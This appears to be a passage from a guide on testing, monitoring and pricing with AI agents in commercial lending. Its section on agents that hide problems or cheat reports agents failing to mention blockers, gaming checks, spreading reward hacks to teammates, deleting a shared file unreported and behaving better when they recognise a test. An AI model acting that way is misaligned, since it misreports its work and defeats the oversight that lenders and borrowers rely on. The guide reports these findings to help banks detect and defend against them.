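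## Testing an agent before launch and monitoring it afterwards

Before a bank relies on an agent's drafts, it needs to know how often the agent would miss something like the warehouse sale. The vendor can't provide that rate because it depends on the bank's own borrowers, documents and policy. The bank has to test the agent on files for which it already knows the right answers, and keep checking after launch.

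### Past files with known answers

The easiest test material to find is the bank's own archive of loan files from recent years. Staff give the agent only the documents the analyst had at the time, then compare the agent's results with the analyst's.

If the finished memorandum is still in the folder, the agent can copy its figures and get a perfect score. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in real work. Accounts from later years cause the same problem, because an agent that has seen the pump maker's 2025 earnings can easily judge a forecast made in 2024.

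Past analysts' work is also a weak standard. If analysts made material errors in 4 of 100 old files, an agent that repeats all four errors will match their work more often than one that corrects them, by 100 files to 96. Agreement with the final decision is an even weaker measure. If the committee approved 90 of the 100 loans, software that approves everything would agree with it 90% of the time.

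*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) grades financial models built by agents against observed professional practice. A bank could do something similar by having two analysts rework each file separately and a senior credit officer settle the differences. Where competent people disagree, for example about whether a lease counts as debt, the answer key should accept both views. At six hours per analyst per file, 300 files would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. The bank can save much of that time by reworking only the figures that could change the approval, the risk grade or the terms.

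Repayment looks like a more objective standard, but the bank observes it only for loans it made. Suppose it approved 700 of 1,000 requests, and the agent would have approved 40 of the 300 that the bank refused. Nobody knows whether those 40 companies would have repaid. The 700 aren't a fair sample either, because the committee chose them partly for reasons that weren't recorded in the file. Insolvency registers show which refused companies later failed, but some may have failed because they didn't get the loan. Some consumer lenders address this problem by approving a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse, but few banks would want to do that with €10m loans.

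### Planted errors and missing documents

An archive may contain only a few disguised one-off gains, so the bank has to add some. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this approach with American mortgage applications in *MortarBench*. They edited a synthetic bank statement to give a question the answer they wanted, such as exactly three "buy now, pay later" payments, then updated the applicant's form to match where necessary.

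To plant the warehouse gain, staff would have to add €1m to "other operating income" and make matching changes to the notes, the cash flow statement and the balance sheet. If they changed only one line, the totals would no longer add up, and code would find the error without the agent having to understand the accounts.

Each altered file also needs an unaltered copy, because an agent that flags every file catches every planted error. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, used 109 such pairs to test an AI judge that grades spreadsheets. The judge missed 3.4% of the planted errors, but 11% of the errors that experts found when they graded 12 spreadsheets built by agents. Even when experts try to hide them, planted errors seem easier to find than natural ones, so a bank should expect its agent to do somewhat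 worse in use than in the test.

The numbers in a test file also need some thought, because an agent can reach the right answer by the wrong method. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added up the wrong four quarters to get annual EBITDA but still reached the expected figure because the quarters were nearly equal. If the pump maker's test file has steady earnings, it will not expose this mistake.

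To test how the agent handles missing documents, staff remove the factory valuation from one file, the holding company's accounts from another and a page of notes from a third. The agent should state clearly that the document is missing. The test set should also include the complicated loans the bank makes. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists scenarios for credit memoranda that a bank could use as a starting point, including groups with several subsidiaries and guarantors, cross-border loans, and loans that depend on collateral.

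### Repeated runs and parallel running

An agent can give different answers about the same file on different days, so the bank should run each file several times. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on insurance tasks and found that performance dropped by 20% when an agent had to succeed in every repeated run, a drop that a single run would not have shown.

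However, running an agent repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary between runs. Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question and answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the second version wrong 76% of the time when it had got the first wrong, but only 7% of the time when it had got the first right. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs in the model rather than chance, though some questions may be harder than others. Either way, a bank gains little by running an agent five times and taking the most common answer, because the agent may treat the warehouse gain as ordinary income all five times. Running the agent five times on 60 files also still tests it on only 60 files.

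Once the agent has passed its tests on old files, the bank can have the agent and its analysts work on the same new ones. Each analyst finishes the file without seeing the agent's draft, and a third person resolves the differences without knowing who wrote which draft. The bank also learns its analysts' error rate, which few banks know and which the agent has to beat. Comparing the drafts won't reveal a mistake that both contain, so the third person should also redo the analysis for a few files where the drafts agree.

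### How many files the bank needs

Suppose the agent makes no material error in 60 files. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out error rates much above 5%, but a rate of 3% or 4% remains quite possible. To show that the rate is below 1%, the bank needs about 300 files without a material error. As a rule of thumb, with no errors in *n* files, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

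| True rate of material errors | Chance of no errors in 60 files | Chance of no errors in 300 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 22% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | Almost none |

The larger test, which requires 300 files without an error, would often reject a good agent. An agent that errs in 0.5% of files is well below a 1% limit, but it would fail this test 78% of the time. The bank could allow one error, but it would then need 473 files to support the same conclusion.

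Even this isn't enough for the largest loans. In the earlier example with an average loss of €500,000 per error, the agent broke even only if it added at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Just to show that its total error rate is below 0.2%, the agent would have to process about 1,500 files without an error, and a bank that makes a few hundred large loans a year doesn't have that many. So although a bank can identify a bad agent by testing it, it can't confirm that a good one is safe enough to use on such loans without a person checking the main figures.

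Catch rates measured on small samples are also uncertain. Voboril's policy checker at Erste Bank marked 11 of 13 known exceptions correctly (85%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 96% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so the checker might miss as few as one exception in 25 or as many as two in five. To show a catch rate above 90%, an agent would have to find all of 29 planted errors.

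Before testing the agent, the bank should write down the pass mark, the number of files and the definition of a material error. Otherwise, people who want to launch the agent will be tempted to decide afterwards that its errors weren't material. The bank should also withhold some files from the developers. In the banking system that Gibert and colleagues describe, coding agents changed the templates and prompts between rounds, mostly to fix defects that the AI judge had found. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but that judge's scores will then rise even if the papers get better only by its own criteria. To check for this, Gibert and colleagues had a panel of other models regrade the papers from the first and last rounds. For a bank, having people grade the withheld files would be a better check.

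### What published tests have found

No public test measures how often an agent's analysis of a private company would lead to the wrong loan, which is what a bank would most like to know. The closest tests cover parts of credit analysis.

MortarBench has 188 cases, built from 47 questions that loan officers asked a working chatbot. For each case, the model reads a bank statement covering 60 days and a standard application form. It answers yes or no, or lists the transactions or accounts that fit the question. Toles and colleagues score the lists by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that belong there) with recall (the share of the right items that the list includes):

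F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three transactions are correct and the model lists those three plus a wrong one, precision is 75%, recall is 100% and F1 is 86%.

The best of seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an average F1 of 80.8%. It scored 97% on yes-or-no questions but only 72% on lists of transactions. It almost never left out a transaction that belonged, but roughly a third of its lists included at least one that didn't belong, such as a personal loan counted as a "buy now, pay later" payment. Toles and colleagues then had models rate their confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and dropped everything below 5. This raised Gemini's score to 83.6% and improved the scores of five of the other six models. They chose the cut-off by trying several values with Gemini, so part of its gain may come from picking the value that suited it best. Adding a mortgage guide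 of the kind a human underwriter would consult did not help, probably because it deals mainly with procedure.

These models are a generation behind the current ones, which would probably score higher. Some of the team also work at Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped fund the research.

Poeltl and colleagues' benchmark, MBABench-2.0, tests more recent models and is much harder. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent must build a financial spreadsheet from scratch, in areas that include commercial banking and debt schedules. The longest task would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. To pass, a spreadsheet must answer every question correctly and break very few of up to 125 other rules, such as keeping assumptions in one place. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working in the Codex coding tool, passed 16% of the tasks. There is no human score for comparison, and a credit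 officer could accept some of the failures, such as poor formatting. More worryingly, the best agent's numbers were right on only 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty, and on 45% of the hard ones.

Among the stronger agents, 85% of the failed attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. In one case, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, a mistake much like the one over the pump maker's warehouse. The agents' own checks were often superficial. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average.

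Other tests cover related work. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) developed the tasks in *BankerToolBench* with 502 investment bankers and found that agents struggled to keep spreadsheets, slides and reports consistent with one another. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) covers day-to-day finance work and includes expert answers, scoring rules and software that a bank could use with its own files.

| Test | What resembles business lending | What differs |
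|---|---|---|
| Toles and colleagues | Checking an application against bank records | Individuals, short synthetic documents, no forecasts |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Forecasts, debt schedules, cash flow | No missing documents to chase and no lending policy |
| Lau and colleagues | Long tasks that produce several linked documents | Deals and pitches, not credit approval |
| Dsouza and colleagues | Judging risk with a firm's own rules | Insurance |
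| Gibert and colleagues | A credit committee paper and annual credit reviews | Listed or rated companies, public information, AI judges |

The study by Gibert and colleagues is the closest to the pump maker's memorandum, but it provides the least evidence about accuracy. A listed company publishes audited accounts and analysts write about it, whereas much of what matters about the pump maker is in its own files or in the relationship manager's head.

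### Agents that hide problems or cheat

Most of these tests measure whether an agent can do the work, but a bank also needs to know whether the agent will report when it can't. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its newest models take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor did. But in two tests, the new models failed more often than the predecessor to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce it.

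In lending, such an agent might fail to open the factory valuation and still write a fluent paragraph about the collateral. A bank can copy OpenAI's remedy by instructing its agent to report every step it couldn't complete. The bank can also use code to record which documents the agent opened, so that the credit officer doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

Agents may also cheat, which here means satisfying a check without doing the work behind it. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a security company that tests AI models, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

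| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table but is also one of the models that more often failed to mention obstacles, so a bank shouldn't infer one kind of honesty from another.

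Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated to pass the test, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw them in the team's record still cheated. Just telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

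Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

Nobody has measured any of these rates in lending. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and a credit file rarely has a test that correct work must fail. But a bank's policy check could come close to being one. If it rejects any valuation older than a year and the pump maker has no newer one, an agent can pass only by changing the date or mislabelling the document. If the bank stores approved memoranda as examples for later agents, that trick could become normal practice. Vaid's results suggest that the bank should remove such a file from the examples instead of just marking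 it as rejected, and should start each loan with a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, but 39% of the time when a new agent took over with written notes. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Test files should therefore look like ordinary ones, with real formatting and no folder called "test".

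### Testing for unequal treatment

A bank can look for unequal treatment by changing only the names in a file and comparing the results. Toles and colleagues added payments from people and companies with invented or common names to bank statements, then asked seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. On average, the models flagged 16% of payments from people with English names and 74% of those from people with other names. Four models flagged every payment from a name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. A name is poor evidence of where money comes from, and the payments were labelled with the name of a network that handles mostly domestic American transfers.

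Such a mistake could affect the pump maker if its founder or main customers had Turkish names. The agent might raise a question about the source of funds that it wouldn't raise for another company, and the question would look reasonable to the credit officer. The bank should therefore compare risk grades, proposed terms and the number of concerns in the text as well as approvals, because a name can affect all of them.

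To interpret the result, the bank also needs to know how often the agent's grade changes when staff rerun the same file. If rerunning 100 unchanged files changes 5 grades, then 6 changes after a swap of names mean very little, but 15 changes, mostly for the worse, indicate a problem. Chance variation of this kind may partly explain the earlier experiment, in which changing applicants' gender altered 14 of 115 outcomes.

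Writing the names in Latin script lowered the rate for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names from 92% to 53%, about the same as for Spanish and French names. A bank can go further and have code replace people's names with neutral labels before the agent assesses the business. Ownership and identity checks need the names, but they can run separately. The agent may also make more mistakes with accounts written in some languages than in others, so the bank should calculate the agent's error rate for each language.

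### Signals to watch after launch

Defaults are too rare and happen too late to show quickly whether the agent works. A book of 500 loans with an annual default rate of 1.5% averages seven or eight defaults a year, but chance alone can usually move the number anywhere from 3 to 13. If the agent's errors raised the true rate by half, to 2.25%, the bank would expect about 11 defaults. The chance of seeing more than 13 in a year would be only about one in four, so the bank would most likely not notice the problem. New loans also tend to default less in their first months, which delays the evidence further.

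Other signals arrive sooner, though each can mislead.

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections that officers make to drafts | At once | Also falls when officers read less carefully |
| Errors in a random sample that analysts redo | Within weeks | Misses rare flaws |
| Average ratios across all files | Within weeks | Also moves with the economy and the mix of borrowers |
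| Policy exceptions that staff discover after approval | Within months | Depends on how hard they look |
| New accounts compared with the memorandum's forecast | 3 to 12 months | A downturn makes every forecast look bad |
| Late payments, broken covenants and lower risk grades | 6 to 24 months | Still few in a small book |

The random sample is the most useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error. Suppose analysts redo 20 files a month without seeing the agent's work, and the bank suspends the agent if they find two or more material errors in a month's sample. An agent that makes material errors in 1% of files would be suspended about once in five years. If the rate rose to 10%, the first month's sample would have a 61% chance of triggering a suspension, but a rise to only 3% could go unnoticed for a long time.

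A small mistake that the agent repeats everywhere is easier to spot in averages than in individual files. If the agent began to overstate every manufacturer's cash by 5%, no single file would look odd, but the average cover for manufacturers would jump that week. Software can track these averages at almost no cost. To tell such a flaw from a change in the economy, the bank could have analysts handle one file in ten without the agent and compare the two groups. Junior staff could also learn by working on those files.

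### Retesting when the model changes

A bank's test of an agent can go out of date because the vendor can replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI updated two models already on the market and published new safety tests for them in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026). A month later, early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers reviewed a version that customers never received.

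The bank's contract should let the bank stay on a fixed version of the agent and require notice before that version is withdrawn. While both the old and new versions are available, staff run them on the same files and look only at the files where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose 300 files produce 12 such differences, and the new version is wrong in 10 of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the bank has good reason to delay the switch. Comparing overall error rates on two different sets of 300 files would be much less likely to detect a difference between the versions.

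The bank should also retest the agent when the surrounding software changes. Poeltl and colleagues found that the same model's pass rate varied greatly with the product it ran in. Because developers fix whatever the last test revealed, the bank should replace some of the test files each time.

### Many banks with the same model

A bank can test its agent thoroughly and still be exposed to an error that its competitors share. Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance per year of a serious flaw in their agent. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two or more banks have one in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten do is negligible. If all ten rely on the same model and the flaw is in the model, the chance that all ten have it at once is 1%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so no bank would see the difference in its test results.

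A company that one bank wrongly refuses can normally apply to another, and the second bank's separate judgement corrects the mistake. If both banks' agents misread the pump maker's accounts in the same way, the second application doesn't help. Errors in the borrower's favour may be worse, because several banks could lend too much to the same industry and then all cut back when the losses appear.

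A bank that builds its own system around a model other banks also use may be less protected from shared errors than it expects. In Poeltl and colleagues' benchmark, the commercial products built around a model greatly affected the quality of the spreadsheets but had much less effect on whether the numbers were right. On one task, seven agents made the same mistake, reporting a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for a movement of 26.4 million. Two banks' memoranda could therefore look quite different and contain the same wrong figure.

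The danger depends on how much of the analysis the model controls. If code calculates the ratios, each bank estimates default risk from its own records, and officers talk to the borrower, a shared misreading can be caught at several points. A widely used model also has many users who might notice a flaw, but they would have to tell one another, and banks now have little reason to publicise such mistakes. Supervisors could collect reports of serious errors from all banks that use a model. They could also test the main models on a common set of files containing planted errors, which they would have to keep secret from the vendors.

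## Setting the structure and price of a loan

Even with a correct analysis of the pump maker, the bank still has to choose what terms to offer, because a company that is too risky on one set of terms may be a sound borrower on another. In structuring the loan, the bank sets the amount, length, repayment schedule, security and covenants. In pricing it, the bank sets the interest margin and fees. An agent can calculate hundreds of combinations in the time a relationship manager needs for one, so any argument for leaving the choice to people has to be based on something other than calculation.

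### How the terms divide the risk

Suppose an analyst has spotted the warehouse gain. The pump maker's cash is then €7.5m and its debt service cover is 1.10, below the bank's minimum of 1.20. Before asking for a policy exception, the relationship manager can try other structures. The figures below assume 5% annual interest and equal annual repayments, apart from the final lump sum in the last row.

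| Structure | Debt payments in the first year | Cover | New loan still owed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10m over five years | €6.8m | 1.10 | €4.0m |
| €8m over five years | €6.3m | 1.19 | €3.2m |
| €10m over seven years | €6.23m | 1.20 | €5.7m |
| €10m over five years, half of it due at the end | €5.8m | 1.29 | €7.0m |

The seven-year loan narrowly passes the test and the loan with the large final payment passes easily, but the company earns no more money in either case, and both keep more of the bank's money at risk for longer. The large final payment would also require the company to find an extra €5m in the fifth year, probably by borrowing again, and possibly during a recession. The €8m loan leaves the bank with the least to lose but narrowly fails the test. The founder would also have to find the other €2m, because half a production hall earns nothing.

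A longer loan is easier for the company to service but costs more. The company would pay about €2.0m in interest on the new loan over seven years, compared with €1.5m over five.

Security reduces what the bank loses in a default without making default less likely. A mortgage on the new hall would let the bank sell the building, but the company could no longer pledge it to another lender. The founder's €1m guarantee may be worth less than that if most of the founder's wealth is in the pump maker's shares, which will lose their value just when the bank calls on the guarantee. But a founder who could lose their house is also less likely to abandon a struggling company.

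With €30m of debt and true EBITDA of €9m, the company would breach a covenant capping debt at 3.5 times EBITDA if EBITDA fell by about 5%. The bank could then ask for more security, a higher margin or early repayment, and the company would have to negotiate in a bad year. The contract's definition of EBITDA matters as much as the cap, because if it includes one-off gains, the company could avoid a breach by selling another warehouse.

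### Building the margin

The margin is what the borrower pays on top of a benchmark interest rate. Banks commonly calculate it by adding up what the loan costs them. Suppose the bank's statistical model gives the pump maker a 1.5% probability of default when the accounts include the warehouse gain, and 2.5% when they don't. The bank expects to lose 40% of the exposure in a default.

| Part of the margin | With the gain | Without the gain |
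|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.5% × 40% = 0.60% | 2.5% × 40% = 1.00% |
| Capital | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Funding | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Operations | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Margin | 3.00% | 3.40% |

The capital charge is the return shareholders require on the money the bank must hold against unexpected losses. If the bank holds €1m against this loan and shareholders want 12% a year, the charge is €120,000 a year, or 1.20% of the €10m loan. Funding is what the bank itself pays above the benchmark rate to borrow for five years, and operations covers the staff and systems needed to run the loan.

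A bank that believed the 1.5% figure would undercharge by 0.40 percentage points, or €40,000 in the first year. The shortfall shrinks each year as the company repays the loan, and totals €120,000 over five years.

The sum leaves out fees, tax and the interest that a defaulting borrower stops paying, and it uses the same probability of default every year. It also keeps capital fixed, although many large banks must hold more against a riskier borrower. If the weaker grade required €1.2m instead of €1m, the capital charge would rise to 1.44% and the right margin to 3.64%.

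Structure and price also depend on each other. If the loss in a default were 60% without the mortgage on the hall, the margin would have to be 3.90%, half a percentage point higher than with it. A bank that lets an agent propose the security therefore also lets it propose part of the price.

### Testing the reasons for leaving terms to people

Bargaining usually starts from this calculated margin. *AI-Driven Commercial Loan Pricing* (Riemer, Torres and colleagues, 2023), a Boston Consulting Group white paper, describes relationship managers who begin with a grid of prices by loan type, length and risk. Most banks add a minimum that covers costs and a target return. Within those limits, managers rely on experience to judge what the client will pay.

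The need to negotiate loan terms is still the most obvious reason to leave them to people, but it is a weaker reason than it was. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested AI agents that bargained over supply contracts. Agents that exchanged structured offers reached agreement 96.4% of the time, and those built on the strongest models achieved 98.3% efficiency, leaving very little of the possible joint gain unused. Removing the agents' written messages hardly changed the average split between buyer and seller, but it moved the split towards buyers with some models and towards sellers with others. A bank would care more about the split than about efficiency, because an efficient deal can still give the borrower nearly all the benefit.

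Loan contracts also deal largely with what happens if things go wrong. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate and then carry out supplier contracts. The agents agreed on efficient contracts when the future was fairly predictable. When it was very uncertain, they often agreed on terms that were inefficient or impossible to meet, and did worse than simple rules of thumb. This suggests that a bank could let an agent negotiate a quarter of a point on the margin well before it should let the agent negotiate covenants.

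A better reason is that some of what the bank knows about a borrower is hard to write down. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, call this soft information. Hard information, such as last year's sales, means the same to everyone, but the meaning of soft information depends partly on its context and on who collected it. A relationship manager could rate the risk that the pump maker's founder retires as 3 out of 5, but a colleague's 3 might mean something else. The manager may also not know that a remark over lunch matters until the bank has to choose between a five-year and a seven-year loan.

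There is good evidence that such information is worth having. *Can soft information survive organizational distance?* (Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues) examined 550 loan applications from mid-sized companies at a large European bank. The tone of the loan officers' written comments affected the bank's decisions and helped to predict which companies would default, though the comments had less influence when the officer worked far from headquarters. The study measured tone with text-analysis software, so a machine can use at least some soft information once a person has written it down. The findings therefore support having people visit the borrower more than they support having people set the price.

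Conversation may become more valuable as borrowers start to use language models themselves. On an online credit platform, ChatGPT improved the writing in loan applications but reduced the soft information in them, according to *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026). A bank can learn very little about a company from the polish of its business plan if every company sends a polished one.

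Another argument is that a concession on one loan may pay for itself through the customer's other business with the bank. Suppose the pump maker asks for 0.25 points off its margin, which would cost the bank €25,000 in the first year and €75,000 over five years. The company also pays the bank €60,000 a year in fees for payments and currency exchange. Software can add up those fees better than a busy manager can, but it can't easily predict whether the finance director would move the accounts to another bank.

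A bank's agreement with a long-standing client may also include unwritten terms. *How artificial intelligence reshapes the effects of relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi) compares Italian banks before and after the start of the Covid-19 crisis. Banks without AI in their credit scoring gave long-standing clients worse terms in normal times and better ones in the crisis, as if the clients had been paying for insurance. Banks with AI scoring treated them about the same in both periods. The rates those banks charged also varied more with the company's own results. They charged 0.35 points less when EBITDA was €0.8m higher, while the other banks charged 0.13 points less. These findings are correlations and concern scoring models from around 2020, but they suggest that an error like the warehouse gain could affect the price more at a bank that relies heavily on software.

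The last argument for having a person devise the terms is that someone must be accountable for them. This is a good reason to require a named person to approve the terms, but a credit officer can be accountable for a structure that an agent proposed, provided the officer understands it and was free to choose another.

### The case for letting software set the price

Software already sets the price of many consumer loans, and human discretion has a mixed record. Cerqueiro, Degryse and Ongena (2011), in *Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting*, found that seemingly identical small and medium-sized companies often paid quite different interest rates. They attribute the differences to loan officers' discretion, which greatly affected the price but had very little effect on whether the bank granted the loan. Discretion mattered most for small, unsecured loans to companies about which little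 was known. Some of the variation in rates may reflect soft information, but some probably reflects which borrowers had nowhere else to borrow.

In American car lending, the lender sets a list price and limits, and the dealer's staff negotiate the final rate within those limits. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, by Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, estimated that this bargaining raised profits by about 11%, and that prices set centrally by software could have raised profits by up to 20% more. So local staff seem to know something useful, but a lender with data on every sale may know more. The paper also mentions class-action lawsuits that accused car lenders of discriminating through negotiated prices.

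*Rise of the Machines* has stronger evidence because it comes from a randomised experiment. Car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex and risky ones, which weakens the case for reserving difficult loans for human judgement. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

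Evidence from car loans doesn't apply well to the pump maker, though. Even a complex car loan involves one borrower, one vehicle and a few figures, and the lender makes thousands of them. A bank that negotiates only a few dozen leverage covenants a year can't learn from experience how manufacturers respond to them. Riemer and colleagues found that most banks don't even keep detailed records of negotiations or of the offers that clients refused.

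Riemer and colleagues got around this by creating artificial refusals and training one neural network to act as the client and another as the relationship manager. They report that the resulting prices raised the average risk-adjusted return from 1.92% to 2.42%, an improvement of 26%. But the 2.42% is the model's own forecast. The same model forecast 2.06% for the prices that lenders actually charged, and the gain over that figure is about 17%. The test data came from an online platform where clients compare similar loans, and the calculation assumed that price alone determined whether clients accepted.

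The closest study to business lending is *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which examines a Chinese lender whose AI model recommends whether to lend to a small business, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and decides. The lender used the AI alone until 2023, when a legal cap on interest rates led the system to refuse too many applicants. Officers overrode a recommendation to refuse in 61% of the loans they approved.

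An update by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) covers 18,490 loans and shows how far the officers departed from the AI's terms.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The officers lent more, for longer and at a lower price. The average effect on the lender's profit was probably close to zero, and even its sign depends on the assumptions. In the 2025 version, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent on average, but the update shows a gain of 0.2%. One difference is that Chen and colleagues changed the interest rate they assumed for loans the AI would have refused. Both results also rely on an assumption about how often borrowers would have defaulted on the AI's terms, which nobody observed.

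Officers added more value to a loan when their notes mentioned soft information, such as a son willing to help pay the interest. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower (by 1.0% of the loan), when they were behind their colleagues on approvals (0.7%) and at the busiest hours (0.2%). In July 2024 the lender began judging officers by their default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. The harm from hometown ties then fell from 1.6% to a statistically insignificant 0.3%, but the harm from falling behind colleagues grew. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman) likewise found that officers who relied on soft information made worse loans when they were busy and around weekends and holidays.

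So who sets the terms matters less than the conditions in which they work. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that machine learning used hard information much better than loan officers did, while the officers used striking figures, such as a jump in cash flow, to decide where to ask questions. One sensible division of the work, then, would be for software to calculate the price of the pump maker's loan and for a person to find out why the company's income suddenly rose.

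Replacing people with AI agents wouldn't remove bias. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model approved a loan for a holiday when the applicant wrote formally and refused it when the applicant wrote casually. With Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, fluent English raised approvals by 3.5 percentage points over error-filled English, and only 1% of the model's explanations mentioned the applicant's English. A bank can at least rerun an application through a model with different wording, which it can't do with a loan officer who remembers the first version.

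### When an agent writes the list of options

A bank can divide the work of setting loan terms by having an agent propose several structures and a person pick one. McKinsey describes an agent that takes in the client's request, credit profile, collateral and existing debts. It then generates several structures and shows how each would affect the price, the capital the bank must hold and the return on that capital. It also supplies arguments for the relationship manager to use with the client.

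According to McKinsey, pilots at large European banks cut the capital intensity of new loans by 15%. McKinsey compared the final loan structure with the client's original request. Relationship managers also change clients' requests without AI, and McKinsey attributes 10 of the 15 percentage points to managers who understand capital rules well. A loan that requires less capital isn't necessarily safer, and the rules may understate the risk of a structure chosen to reduce capital.

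Deloitte's *AI in lending* describes a system that suggests ways to address a breach of lending policy. For a client whose debt is 40% of income when the limit is 35%, it suggests earning more, spending less, borrowing less, or adding CHF 50,000 to the down payment or collateral. These suggestions feed into the relationship manager's proposal. But extra collateral would leave the ratio at 40%, so the bank would still need an exception, though it would have a better argument for one.

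Few named banks seem to have said publicly who sets loan terms when AI agents are involved. Customers Bank comes closest, saying it expects its bankers to concentrate on structuring deals. At DBS, a credit manager makes the final decision on a loan whose amount an agent may have recommended, but it is unclear who chooses the margin and covenants. McKinsey writes that the front line "retains ownership of client outcomes", which could describe a manager who designs every loan or one who accepts the first option offered.

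Suppose the bank tells its agent to list only those structures for the pump maker's loan that comply with policy. Of the four in the earlier table, the agent would drop the €8m loan, which misses the minimum by 0.01, and offer the seven-year loan and the one with €5m due at the end. The relationship manager then chooses between those two, but whoever wrote the instruction has already decided that the bank will take more risk for longer instead of granting a small exception. The credit committee may never learn that there was an alternative.

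Ranking has a similar effect. If the agent sorts options by return on capital, the one that uses the least capital will tend to come first, and a busy manager will tend to pick whichever comes first. A bank can test for this by shuffling the order in a sample of files. With three options, managers should pick each position about a third of the time if order has no effect. If they pick the first option 70% of the time, the order is influencing many of their decisions.

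The agent's list of options should always include the client's original request, a smaller loan and a refusal, and should label options that need a policy exception instead of hiding them. The agent should also state what it was told to optimise, so that a person can disagree with that aim. This is hard to do by comparing three options that were all chosen to meet it.

### Keeping the choice real

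As a safeguard, a person can write down a proposal before opening the agent's list. The proposal needs only the amount, length, security, main covenants and lowest acceptable margin, and might take 15 minutes to write for a loan like the pump maker's. People tend to stay close to the first number they see, so a credit officer who starts from the agent's seven years may never seriously consider five. The credit officer is a better choice to write the proposal than the relationship manager, who may copy the client's request and may earn more if the loan is larger.

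The bank can then compare the two over time. If the final terms follow the agent's proposal in 90 of the 100 files where it differed from the officer's, the agent is in effect setting the terms. That might be fine if the officers can explain what changed their minds, but if they can't, their first proposals have become a formality.

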